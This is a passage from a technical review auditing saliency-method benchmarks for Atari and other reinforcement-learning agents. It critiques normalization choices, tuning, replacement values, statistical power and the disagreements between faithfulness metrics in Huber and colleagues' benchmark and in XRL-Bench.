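| Divide by the original state's output | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| Stretch to run from 0 to 1 | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They therefore divided the Q-value curves by the original output and left the advantage curves unchanged. Stretching performed worst because the agents sometimes value a fully replaced state above the original. If the replaced state has a Q-value of 12 and the original has 10, a partly restored state with a Q-value of 14 gets (14 − 12)/(10 − 12) = −1, and the negative denominator turns the curve upside down.

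A small standard deviation is a poor reason to prefer a scale. Dividing every unscaled Q-value by 10 would reduce the standard deviations in the first row to between 0.52 and 1.02, lower than those of the winning option, without changing the ranking of saliency methods. The standard deviations also pool the scores from black and random replacement, so they partly measure how far apart those two tests are. Huber and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues for the criterion, but Tomsett and colleagues offer variance only as an initial assessment and add that a high variance may be acceptable, since some images are harder than others.

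Dividing by the original Q-value affects which states count most. Suppose restoring a few pixels raises the Q-value to 5 above its original level in two states, whose original Q-values are 1 and 50. After division, the first state scores 6 and the second 1.1, so states with small Q-values dominate the average instead of states with large ones. Ranking the methods within each state and averaging the ranks would have avoided the problem, because dividing all of a state's curves by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

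Division also makes the scores hard to interpret. Every divided curve ends at 1, yet Occlusion Sensitivity averages 5.65 on Frostbite. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the other scores suggest, then the agent valued partly restored states at more than five times the real one on average. Some of these high values may be legitimate. A Pac-Man frame with its pellets restored and its ghosts still missing is a better position than the real one, and a map that ranks pellets above ghosts deserves credit for restoring the pellets first. But a network can also assign too high a value to an unfamiliar image, and the area under the curve doesn't distinguish the two cases.

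### Tuning on ten Pac-Man states

Perturbation methods have settings, such as the size of the patch, and researchers often pick them by eye. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, computed Noise Sensitivity from the network's raw outputs partly because this gave sharper maps. To choose settings less subjectively, Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations across the five methods and scored each one with the insertion test itself. They averaged the scores over black and random replacement and gave the Q-value and the advantage equal weight.

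Running all these combinations on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they looked for ten Pac-Man states that could stand in for the rest. They tested 22 candidate sets. The best came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks important but dissimilar moments of play. The ranking of the 28 Occlusion variants on this set closely matched the ranking on the full 1,000 states, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value.

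These correlations slightly overstate how representative the chosen set is, because it was the best of 22. They also cover only Occlusion Sensitivity with patches 4 to 10 pixels wide, whereas the benchmark used patches 2 pixels wide. Nobody checked whether the ten states were representative for RISE or LIME, which accounted for most of the 4,918 combinations.

The ten states come from the recording that the benchmark then scores. Huber and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning has no separate test set. The ten states make up only 1% of the Pac-Man states and none of the other games' states, so the overlap can't have had much direct effect, though neighbouring states look very similar. Letting the agent play again would easily have supplied fresh states.

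A limit on running time probably had more effect. To keep the final experiment manageable, Huber and colleagues used the best settings that took at most three seconds per map, not the best overall.

| Method | Best score (seconds per map) | Score of the version used (seconds per map) |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 7.03 (12.05) | 1.46 (3.00) |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 6.76 (10.94) | 2.33 (2.80) |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 (11.38) | 4.23 (2.75) |
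| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 (10.73) | 2.55 (1.71) |
| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 (3.13) | 3.86 (2.08) |
| RISE | 3.21 (5.09) | 2.66 (1.54) |
| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 (5.79) | 0.94 (2.62) |

The scores can be compared only within a row, because the researchers appear to have standardized each method's scores separately; the scores for the ten settings of Noise Sensitivity add up to zero. Within rows, the three-second limit removed most of the advantage that SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity had over their own average settings, but almost none of the advantage that LIME with SLIC had. On a graphics card slightly more than four times as fast, the one-pixel versions of SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity would have met the limit. The benchmark therefore ranks the methods as they run in three seconds on one machine, which is useful to someone with a similar time limit but less so to someone who can wait twelve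 seconds for a better map.

### Noise Sensitivity and the output layer

Before the insertion test, Huber and colleagues ran the parameter-randomization check from the first section. They measured the similarity between the maps by rank correlation, an index of visual structure, and a comparison of edge directions. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures, so unrelated maps don't get high similarity scores.

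Most methods passed the randomization test. LIME's maps kept their edges after randomization, but Huber and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines don't depend on what the network has learned. The test did reveal a real problem with Noise Sensitivity. Its maps changed little when the output layer's trained weights were randomized, even though that layer computes the value of each action.

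The researchers then changed one component at a time. Covering circles with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring a pixel by the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change across all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that hiding a pixel changes the activity of the last hidden layer by Δh, and that the output layer multiplies this change by a table of weights W. Noise Sensitivity gives the pixel a score of ½‖WΔh‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers centred on zero, the expected score is proportional to ‖Δh‖², the squared size of the change in the hidden layer. Any random W therefore gives roughly the same ranking of pixels, and the trained W may give a similar one. By contrast, the chosen action's Q-value changes by a single weighted sum of the entries of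 Δh, which can be large, zero or negative depending on the weights.

This is the most solid result in the paper. It doesn't depend on a replacement value for the test or a choice of normalization, and the experiment with the two ingredients identifies the cause. It also supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that Noise Sensitivity mixes all the actions together. But the main table gives an insertion score only for the original version, so it doesn't show how the repaired version compares with the other methods.

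### Random shades against black

The two replacements give very different rankings. The ranks in the table below come from the mean scores that Huber and colleagues report for the Q-value. Each cell gives the rank under random replacement, then the rank under black replacement, where 1 is the best of eight.

| Map | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 7 → 1 | 3 → 5 | 6 → 1 | 3 → 4 |
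| Noise Sensitivity | 4 → 7 | 6 → 6 | 3 → 7 | 2 → 7 |
| SARFA | 3 → 6 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 4 → 6 |
| RISE | 1 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 8 → 2 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 8 → 3 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 5 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 7 → 2 | 5 → 2 |
| LIME, SLIC | 6 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 3 | 6 → 1 |
| Random numbers | 2 → 8 | 7 → 7 | 2 → 8 | 7 → 8 |
| Rank correlation | −0.79 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

For Pac-Man, the squared rank differences add up to 150, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 150/(8 × 63) = −0.79. The ranking under random shades would therefore predict the ranking under black better if it were reversed. The random maps do not explain this disagreement. Without them, the correlations are −0.79, 0.57, −0.68 and −0.71, and the disagreement on Space Invaders gets worse.

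Breakout is the exception, and it isn't obvious why. The agent's skill doesn't explain it, because Space Invaders is the other game in the benchmark that DQNs play well. Breakout also has the largest standard deviations in the table, so chance may have affected its ranking more than the other games' rankings.

Changing the output from the Q-value to the advantage matters less than changing the replacement, at least on three of the four games. These rank correlations are also calculated from the main table.

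| Game | Q-value, random and black | Advantage, random and black | Black, Q-value and advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.79 | −0.88 | 0.57 |
| Breakout | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Frostbite | −0.71 | −0.74 | 0.63 |
| Space Invaders | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.31 |

Much of the disagreement in the last column comes from SARFA. Under black replacement, it ranks first on three games and second on Breakout when the test tracks the advantage, but sixth, eighth, sixth and sixth when the test tracks the Q-value. Leaving SARFA out raises the correlations in that column to 0.89, 0.68, 0.99 and 0.61. This is expected, because SARFA and the advantage both ignore a change that shifts every Q-value equally.

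### Where random maps do better

Each version of the test compares seven methods with the random maps on four games, which makes 28 comparisons. The counts below, again calculated from the main table, show how many the random maps won.

| Version of the test | Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders | Total of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, random shades | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Advantage, random shades | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
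| Q-value, black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage, black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With random shades and the advantage, the random maps beat every method on Frostbite and Space Invaders, as Huber and colleagues point out. The margin is only 0.02 on each game. The random maps score 0.40 against Noise Sensitivity's 0.38 on Frostbite, and 0.89 against 0.87 for two forms of LIME on Space Invaders. The standard deviations are about 1.2 and 4, respectively, so the test can't distinguish the saliency methods from chance on these games.

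The good results under black replacement also need caution, because random maps are easy to beat there. Most of an Atari frame is black or nearly black, so a random map spends most of its early steps restoring black pixels to a black picture, which changes nothing. Any map that ranks the visible objects first avoids this, even one that simply ranks pixels by brightness without using the network. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector as a baseline for this reason. Huber and colleagues have no such baseline, so we can't tell from their scores under black how much a method reveals about the agent beyond where the objects are.

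### Grey patches instead of black

During tuning, Huber and colleagues noticed that the colour used to build a map affected its score, so they reran Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches and kept its other settings the same. The table compares the mean scores for the Q-value.

| Game | Random shades, black patches | Random shades, grey patches | Black, black patches | Black, grey patches | Black, random map |
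|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 0.54 | 2.98 | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Breakout | −0.72 | −0.83 | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite | 0.56 | 3.54 | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

On Pac-Man, changing the patches to grey raises Occlusion Sensitivity's score from 0.54 to 2.98 under random replacement and lowers it from 3.08 to 0.32 under black replacement. The network, states and formula stay the same. With grey patches, the method has the best score on three games under random replacement but scores slightly below random numbers on all four under black replacement.

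This is probably because black occlusion gives an empty black background a score near zero, so the visible objects rank highest. That is the right order for a test that starts from a black frame. The random shades range evenly from black to white and average to mid-grey, so a grey patch resembles a blurred version of the random replacement. Huber and colleagues avoided deletion so as not to favour methods that resemble the test, but insertion favours them too.

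SARFA behaves similarly. Replacing its black circles with blurred ones raises its advantage score on Pac-Man from −0.74 to 1.12 under random replacement but lowers it from 1.70 to 0.23 under black replacement. This surprised the researchers, because blurring is meant to avoid having to choose a colour. On Space Invaders, the score under black replacement falls less, from 0.59 to 0.44, and the blurred version still beats every other method in the main table.

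Tuning could easily have selected grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity instead of black. Averaged over the two replacements on all 1,000 Pac-Man states, the method scores 1.81 on the Q-value with black patches and 1.65 with grey. With grey patches, it would have led the main table under random-shade replacement and failed under black replacement. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared fewer methods, Huber and colleagues named Occlusion Sensitivity the best method for their agents and said they had to change its patches from grey to black to get good results. Readers can see how much that change affected the ranking only in the later version, which uses both replacements.

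Later researchers have not settled on one replacement value for every game. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) runs both insertion and deletion and sets a separate reference value for each environment. This makes sense when backgrounds differ, but it still favours any saliency method that uses the same value.

### How many independent states the benchmark has

Small differences between averages are less secure than they look with 1,000 states per game, because the states come from a stream of play and are not independent. A ghost that is in the corner in one state is still near the corner in the next. If the agent chooses an action every fourth frame, as is usual on Atari, 1,000 consecutive choices last little more than a minute. The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the average over endless play. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of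 the number of states only if the states are independent.

The paper doesn't report how similar the scores of neighbouring states are, so the size of the problem has to be assumed. Let φ be the autocorrelation, the correlation between one state's score and the next one's, and suppose that it fades to φ² two states apart, φ³ three apart and so on. Each state has neighbours on both sides, so for a long stream of n states with standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is

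(σ²/n) × (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + 2φ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The average is therefore as precise as one from n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent states, the effective sample size. For φ = 0.95, this is 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26. An autocorrelation of 0.95 isn't extreme, since the correlation between two scores still falls to a half when they are 14 states apart, about a second of play. Random shades would lower the autocorrelation by adding new noise to each state.

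The next table applies this to two score differences under black replacement. On Frostbite, Occlusion Sensitivity scores 5.65 (standard deviation 3.1) for the Q-value, and random maps score 0.51 (standard deviation 0.4). On Pac-Man, SARFA scores 1.70 (standard deviation 0.8) for the advantage, and Occlusion Sensitivity scores 1.23 (standard deviation 1.6). The last two columns show each lead divided by its standard error, assuming the two scores in each pair are uncorrelated. A lead of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

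| Autocorrelation | Effective sample size | Occlusion over random maps, Frostbite | SARFA over Occlusion, Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 52 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 333 | 30 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 111 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 53 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 26 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

Occlusion Sensitivity's lead over random maps on Frostbite holds under any plausible assumption about how the two scores vary together. In the worst case, where they always move in opposite directions, the lead would still be 7.4 standard errors at φ = 0.95.

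SARFA's lead on Pac-Man is less certain. At φ = 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.22 to 1.16, so Occlusion Sensitivity might be the better method. The lead could still be real, because both methods are scored on the same states. If they tend to do well on the same ones, the difference between them varies less than the table indicates. A correlation of about 0.7 between their scores would bring the lead up to two standard errors.

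Paired scores for the 1,000 states would settle the question. One could subtract Occlusion Sensitivity's score from SARFA's in each state, then measure the standard deviation and autocorrelation of the differences. Neither can be calculated from the two averages and standard deviations in the table.

### Which leads survive

The same calculation, with an effective sample size of 26 and uncorrelated scores, gives a rough check on the paper's other main comparisons.

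| Comparison | Game | Lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA over Occlusion, advantage, black | Breakout | 0.51 | 0.24 | 2.1 |
| SARFA over Occlusion, advantage, black | Frostbite | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| SARFA over Occlusion, advantage, black | Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Occlusion over LIME (Felzenszwalb), Q-value, black | Pac-Man | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.2 |
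| Occlusion over LIME (Quickshift), Q-value, black | Frostbite | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.5 |
| RISE over random maps, Q-value, random shades | Pac-Man | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| RISE over random maps, Q-value, random shades | Frostbite | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| RISE over random maps, Q-value, random shades | Space Invaders | 0.71 | 0.18 | 4.0 |

SARFA beats Occlusion Sensitivity on all four games. The Pac-Man result is inconclusive on its own, but the four results together are conclusive, with a combined lead of 4.4 standard errors. This is the sum of the four leads, each measured in standard errors, divided by the square root of four, which is a standard way to combine independent results.

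Occlusion Sensitivity's first places for the Q-value have much weaker support. It leads the best form of LIME by at most half a standard error on Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME leads on the other two games. Even if all 1,000 states were independent, the Pac-Man lead would be only 1.3 standard errors.

These errors also make the rank correlations calculated above less reliable. Under random shades, the Pac-Man scores for the Q-value all lie between 0.46 and 1.10, with standard errors of up to 0.4, so their order is partly due to chance. The correlation of −0.79 shows that the two replacements disagree, but not that one reverses the other. The change from black to grey patches is better evidence, since the Pac-Man scores moved by 3.3 and 4.4 standard errors.

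The benchmark tested only one agent per game, so it can't show whether a second Pac-Man agent, trained from a different random seed, would give the same ranking.

### Which conclusions hold

The finding that saliency methods depend on their own perturbation holds up, and it matters more than any of the rankings. Huber and colleagues deserve full credit for it. They used two replacements even though one would have given a tidier result, reported the scores of the random maps beside their own, and ran an extra experiment in which their best method lost its lead. They also wrote that no method performed well across all four versions of the test and that other versions might give different results.

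The benchmark paper's recommendation of SARFA for explaining the choice of action holds under black replacement when SARFA uses black circles. LIME with SLIC scores 0.18 higher on Breakout, but this is only half a standard error. Under replacement with random shades, neither SARFA with blurred circles nor Occlusion Sensitivity with grey patches is consistently better. SARFA's advantage scores are 1.12 on Pac-Man, 0.73 on Frostbite, 1.02 on Space Invaders and −0.40 on Breakout, compared with 0.44, 0.66, 1.04 and 0.40 for Occlusion Sensitivity.

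Huber and colleagues offer more evidence for SARFA. In the Pac-Man maps they looked at, SARFA never marked the score display as relevant, while the other methods often did. The score indicates how well the game is going, but by the rules it isn't needed to choose a move, so this result fits the idea that SARFA isolates the choice of action. That interpretation assumes the agent chooses its moves for the reasons the rules suggest, but *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) stresses that a deep network's true reason for a decision is unknown.

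The results only partly support Huber and colleagues' recommendation of Occlusion Sensitivity for explaining the state's value. When its patches match the replacement, it clearly beats random maps on Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, whether the replacement is black or random shades. It is unknown whether it beats LIME. The two are too close to separate under black, and Occlusion Sensitivity's large lead under random shades comes from an unequal comparison, in which it was given grey patches while LIME still filled its superpixels with black. The evidence for RISE, which Huber and colleagues also call suited to the state's value, is weaker. RISE ranks first under random shades on three games, but on two of those it can't be distinguished from random maps, and under black it ranks fourth or fifth on every game.

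Huber and colleagues advise readers to decide on a question first and then choose a method that can answer it. In their example, SARFA with black circles on Pac-Man can show which objects' presence mattered for the agent's move. The same map could not show whether the agent turned left because a corridor was empty, as with the empty patch in the shooting game.

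## Auditing XRL-Bench, where four metrics rank the same methods

Huber and colleagues scored every map with versions of one metric, insertion. XRL-Bench, the other main benchmark of saliency methods for reinforcement-learning agents, uses four metrics, which often rank the same methods differently. This disagreement alone doesn't prove any of the four wrong, because two sound metrics can rank the same two maps in opposite orders.

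### How two sound metrics can reverse an order

Suppose an agent's output depends on three features:

f = 0.6 max(a, b) + 0.3c

Each feature is 1 when visible and 0 when missing. The output is 0.9 when all three features are visible. One saliency map ranks feature a first, and another ranks feature c first.

| Test | a | c | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the chosen feature, and record the output | 0.6 | 0.3 | a |
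| Remove only the chosen feature, and record the fall in output | 0 | 0.3 | c |

Both results are exact. They differ because the first test measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity. Feature a can supply more of the output by itself than c can, but the network can produce the output without a as long as b is there to replace it.

In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that this relationship does not carry over to causes. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) therefore measures necessity by changing only one feature and sufficiency by holding only that feature fixed.

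*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends both ideas to sets of features. A set is sufficient if keeping only its features leaves the output within a tolerance ε of the original, and necessary if removing them brings the output within ε of the baseline. In the example, with ε = 0.3 and a baseline of 0, either a or b alone is sufficient, but the smallest necessary set contains both.

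Game frames contain a lot of this redundancy. A pellet that doesn't move occupies the same pixels in all four of a DQN's frames, so a and b could be two copies of it. Removing only the newest copy may change nothing, while keeping only that copy may be enough for the agent to act on. The conflict disappears if we treat the copies as one feature. Keeping only a and b gives an output of 0.6, and removing both lowers the output by 0.6. For c, both figures are 0.3.

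### Choices that the word "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega analyse such reversals in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if the metrics rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one network output. Because a single example is enough, the label doesn't show that reversals are common. Most pairs of metrics with different formulas would probably qualify.

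Their proof uses four features and an output that equals 20 when all four are present and never falls when a feature is added. They score three maps with three metrics. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change a map predicts and the actual change, here after removing one feature at a time. Sufficiency is the output lost by keeping only the map's top two features, and comprehensiveness is the output lost by removing those two.

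| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric picks a different winner. To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues split a metric into three parts:

- Comparisons: the altered inputs on which the network runs.
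- Assessment: the response that counts in the map's favour on each altered input.
- Aggregation: the rule that combines these assessments into one score, usually the mean.

The two tests of a and c differ in the first two parts. One runs the network on the chosen feature alone and counts a high output as better, while the other runs it on everything else and counts a low output as better. Changing how trials are aggregated can also reverse a ranking. If the output falls by 0.9 and 0.1 in two trials for one map, and by 0.4 in both trials for another, the first map ranks higher by mean and the second ranks higher by minimum.

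Shanklin and colleagues consider why metrics disagree. People may have rival ideas of faithfulness, they may share one idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may agree on a quantity but measure it with different errors. The paper argues mainly for the second explanation. The eight metrics it examines all judge a map by the network's outputs, so they share a basic idea of faithfulness. The three-part scheme reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, which the paper takes as evidence that the metrics define different quantities. Highlighting a feature could mean either that the network needs it or that it is enough by itself, and "faithful" fits both readings.

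The point about the two readings is convincing, but the exact reproduction proves little. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too high also define a quantity exactly, weight plus two kilos. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the reference value for removed features, could count as either part of the definition or a source of error. In the Atari benchmark, the choice of reference value changed the rankings more than any other choice.

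The purpose of an explanation can sometimes settle the matter. US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. For an applicant who wants to know what to fix, a test that changes one factor at a time is more useful here. But such a test misses factors that can replace each other, like the two enemies that occlusion missed.

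### Telling noise from a real difference between metrics

Other researchers treat disagreement as evidence against the metrics themselves. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which found that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They prove that one map can be optimal on ten metrics, including deletion and insertion, provided that the summed scores of any set of features rise with the effect of removing that set. This condition holds if the network adds up separate positive contributions, but it fails for f = 0.6 max(a, b) + 0.3c with a = b = c = 1. Removing b has no effect and removing c lowers the output by 0.3, so b needs a lower score than c. But removing a and b lowers the output by 0.6, while removing a and c lowers it by only 0.3,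 so b also needs a higher score than c. No map can satisfy both requirements, and the theorem does not apply to inputs as redundant as stacked frames.

Repeating the measurement is the most direct way to detect noise. Researchers can score the same methods twice with one metric, on separate samples of play. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations between such repeats for two metrics. If their errors are independent, then roughly

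observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Suppose the two metrics correlate at 0.4. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5, the true correlation is about 0.8, and noise explains most of the disagreement. If both are 0.95, the true correlation is about 0.42, so the metrics would order the methods differently even without noise. Independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero but not below it, so it can't by itself explain a correlation that stays clearly negative over many repeats.

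The next step is to change one part of the metric at a time. If two metrics rank the methods the same way once they use the same replacement value, their different replacement values caused the conflict. If they do so once a pixel is removed from all four frames together, the cause was redundancy between frames.

A repeatable difference in scores can still be an error. If a metric gives scattered maps lower scores because isolated holes in the input disrupt the network, it will do so on every run. Repeating the test can't reveal this error, but comparing maps can when one is known to be better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) judges metrics by how often they rank the map that is very likely more faithful higher.

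### The games, methods and metrics of XRL-Bench

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate agent on each of six games and recorded the agents playing. They work at Fuxi AI Lab, part of the game company NetEase, which makes one of the six, the basketball game Dunk City Dynasty.

| Game | Input to the agent | Actions | Recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 numbers | 52 | 18,889 |
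| Lunar Lander | 8 numbers | 4 | 219,392 |
| Cart Pole | 4 numbers | 2 | 125,228 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 numbers | 2 | 129,248 |
| Breakout | 3 × 84 × 84 image | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | 3 × 84 × 84 image | 6 | 4,000 |

The basketball agent is an actor-critic and the other five are DQNs. The three layers of the image inputs appear to be colour channels of one screenshot. These channels are partly redundant, since a white ball is bright in all three.

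On images, the benchmark compares DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity (under the name Perturbation Saliency). GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients, averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly chosen baselines. On the four games with tabular input, Xiong and colleagues add TabularLIME (a version of LIME) and their own method, TabularSHAP, which trains decision trees to predict the agent's actions from the recorded states, then computes Shapley values for the trees.

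All four metrics alter the K features that a map ranks highest or lowest. Let a(x) be the agent's action in state x and f(x) the network's output for that action:

AIM(K) = share of states where a(x) stays the same after setting the top K features to 0

AUM(K) = share of states where a(x) stays the same after setting the bottom K features to 0

PGI(K) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with a little Gaussian noise on the top K features

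PGU(K) = the same average with the noise on the bottom K features

Each reported score is an area under the curve over values of K. Lower scores are better for AIM and PGU, and higher scores are better for AUM and PGI. Xiong and colleagues define AIM and AUM only in words, and they describe AUM as a disparity between outputs, which would make low values good. But high AUM counts as good in their tables, and a code example in *XRL-Bench* stores the result of AIM as "accuracy", so both metrics almost certainly measure the share of actions that stay unchanged.

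Using AIM and AUM together follows common practice, since the survey by Cheng and colleagues treats removing non-critical features as the counterpart of removing critical ones. But AIM and PGI differ in two ways: AIM erases features and records the action, while PGI changes them slightly and records the output. On Breakout and Pong, that output is presumably a Q-value, because its average change exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability.

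Either difference could reverse a ranking. In the maze game, hiding the fruit lowered every Q-value by 3 but left the action unchanged, so the fruit looks irrelevant if the metric records actions but important if it records Q-values. The size of the alteration also matters. In the example with a, b and c, noise with standard deviation σ on c changes the output by 0.24σ on average. Noise on a changes the output only when the noise is positive, because b otherwise keeps the maximum at 1, but the average change is also 0.24σ. PGI with K = 1 therefore gives a and c the same score, whereas removal gave c a higher one.

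In XRL-Bench, AIM measures the agent's actions after setting features to 0, while PGI measures its Q-values after adding noise to features. When the two metrics disagree, nobody can tell whether the cause is the way features were changed or the output that was measured. Also recording actions under noise, and Q-values after setting features to 0, would have separated these two causes.

### Five image methods under four metrics

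The ranks below, calculated from the published scores, run from 1 for the best method to 5 for the worst.

| Method | Breakout AIM | Breakout AUM | Breakout PGI | Breakout PGU | Pong AIM | Pong AUM | Pong PGI | Pong PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
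| SARFA | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Integrated Gradients is the worst method on Breakout by AIM and the best by PGI. The rank correlations between the metrics differ just as much.

| Pair of metrics | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| AIM and AUM | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| AIM and PGI | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| AIM and PGU | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| AUM and PGI | 0.90 | −0.70 |
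| AUM and PGU | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PGI and PGU | 0.70 | −0.80 |

AUM and PGI rank the methods in nearly the same order on Breakout but in nearly opposite orders on Pong. Each metric's formula is the same in both games, so a fixed difference in what the two metrics measure can't by itself explain the change.

Five methods are too few to show much, though. They can be ranked in only 120 orders, and two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.7, positive or negative, 23% of the time. Six of the table's twelve correlations are that large, when chance alone would produce about three. Only a correlation of 1 or −1 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

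Near-ties make the correlations even more fragile. On Breakout, SARFA, Noise Sensitivity and GradientSHAP have AIM scores of 0.253, 0.258 and 0.260. If SARFA and GradientSHAP swapped scores, a change of 0.007 each, the correlation between AIM and PGI would go from −0.70 to −0.10.

Xiong and colleagues report no standard errors, confidence intervals or repeated runs. If they used all 3,776 Breakout states and these were independent, a score near 0.25 would have a standard error of up to 0.007. With an autocorrelation of 0.95, the example used for the Atari benchmark, the standard error could reach 0.044. The difference between two methods' scores may have a smaller error, since both are scored on the same states, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate how much smaller.

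### Do gradient-based methods win?

From these scores, Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods (here DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients) significantly outperform perturbation-based ones (SARFA and Noise Sensitivity). They also conclude that the theory behind perturbation methods needs strengthening.

On Breakout, all three gradient-based methods beat both perturbation methods on AUM, PGI and PGU, but both perturbation methods beat GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients on AIM. On Pong, all three gradient-based methods beat both perturbation methods on AIM and AUM, though by as little as 0.003 on AUM. The two perturbation methods, SARFA and Noise Sensitivity, beat DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients on PGI, and Noise Sensitivity also beats GradientSHAP on PGU. Over both games, the gradient-based methods win 39 of 48 pairwise comparisons.

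Their advantage is clearer if we subtract the bad score in each pair from the good one, as Blücher and colleagues did with their symmetric relevance gain (SRG). A random order averages 0 on this difference, as it does on SRG, so 0 can substitute for the random baseline that XRL-Bench lacks.

| Method | Breakout, AUM − AIM | Breakout, PGI − PGU | Pong, AUM − AIM | Pong, PGI − PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
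| DeepSHAP | 0.468 | 1.401 | 0.049 | 1.572 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.395 | 1.371 | 0.039 | 1.289 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.360 | 1.448 | 0.041 | 1.443 |
| SARFA | 0.017 | 0.234 | 0.001 | 0.875 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.129 | 0.749 | 0.002 | 1.269 |

All three gradient-based methods now lead in all four columns. The two differences, PGI − PGU and AUM − AIM, rank the methods identically on Pong and correlate at 0.70 on Breakout, which removes much of the conflict between the four original metrics. Some of the leads are still tiny. On Pong, GradientSHAP beats Noise Sensitivity by only 0.020 on PGI − PGU, and no method beats a random order by more than 0.05 on AUM − AIM.

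One scoring rule gave the gradient-based methods an advantage. Xiong and colleagues ranked each map's features by absolute size and by signed value, computed every metric with both rankings, and kept the better result. The two rankings can differ only if a map contains negative scores. SARFA and Noise Sensitivity produce only positive scores, so they got one attempt where the others got two. If the two attempts were equally good apart from independent errors with standard deviation σ, keeping the better one would add 0.56σ on average.

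The rule also means that a single row of the table may combine results from more than one ranking of the features. In a map with scores of 3, −2, 1 and 0, the feature with −2 is second by absolute size but last by signed value, so it could count as important for AIM and unimportant for AUM. The lead of the gradient-based methods on Breakout is probably too large for this rule to explain, but the small leads on Pong might not hold in a fair comparison.

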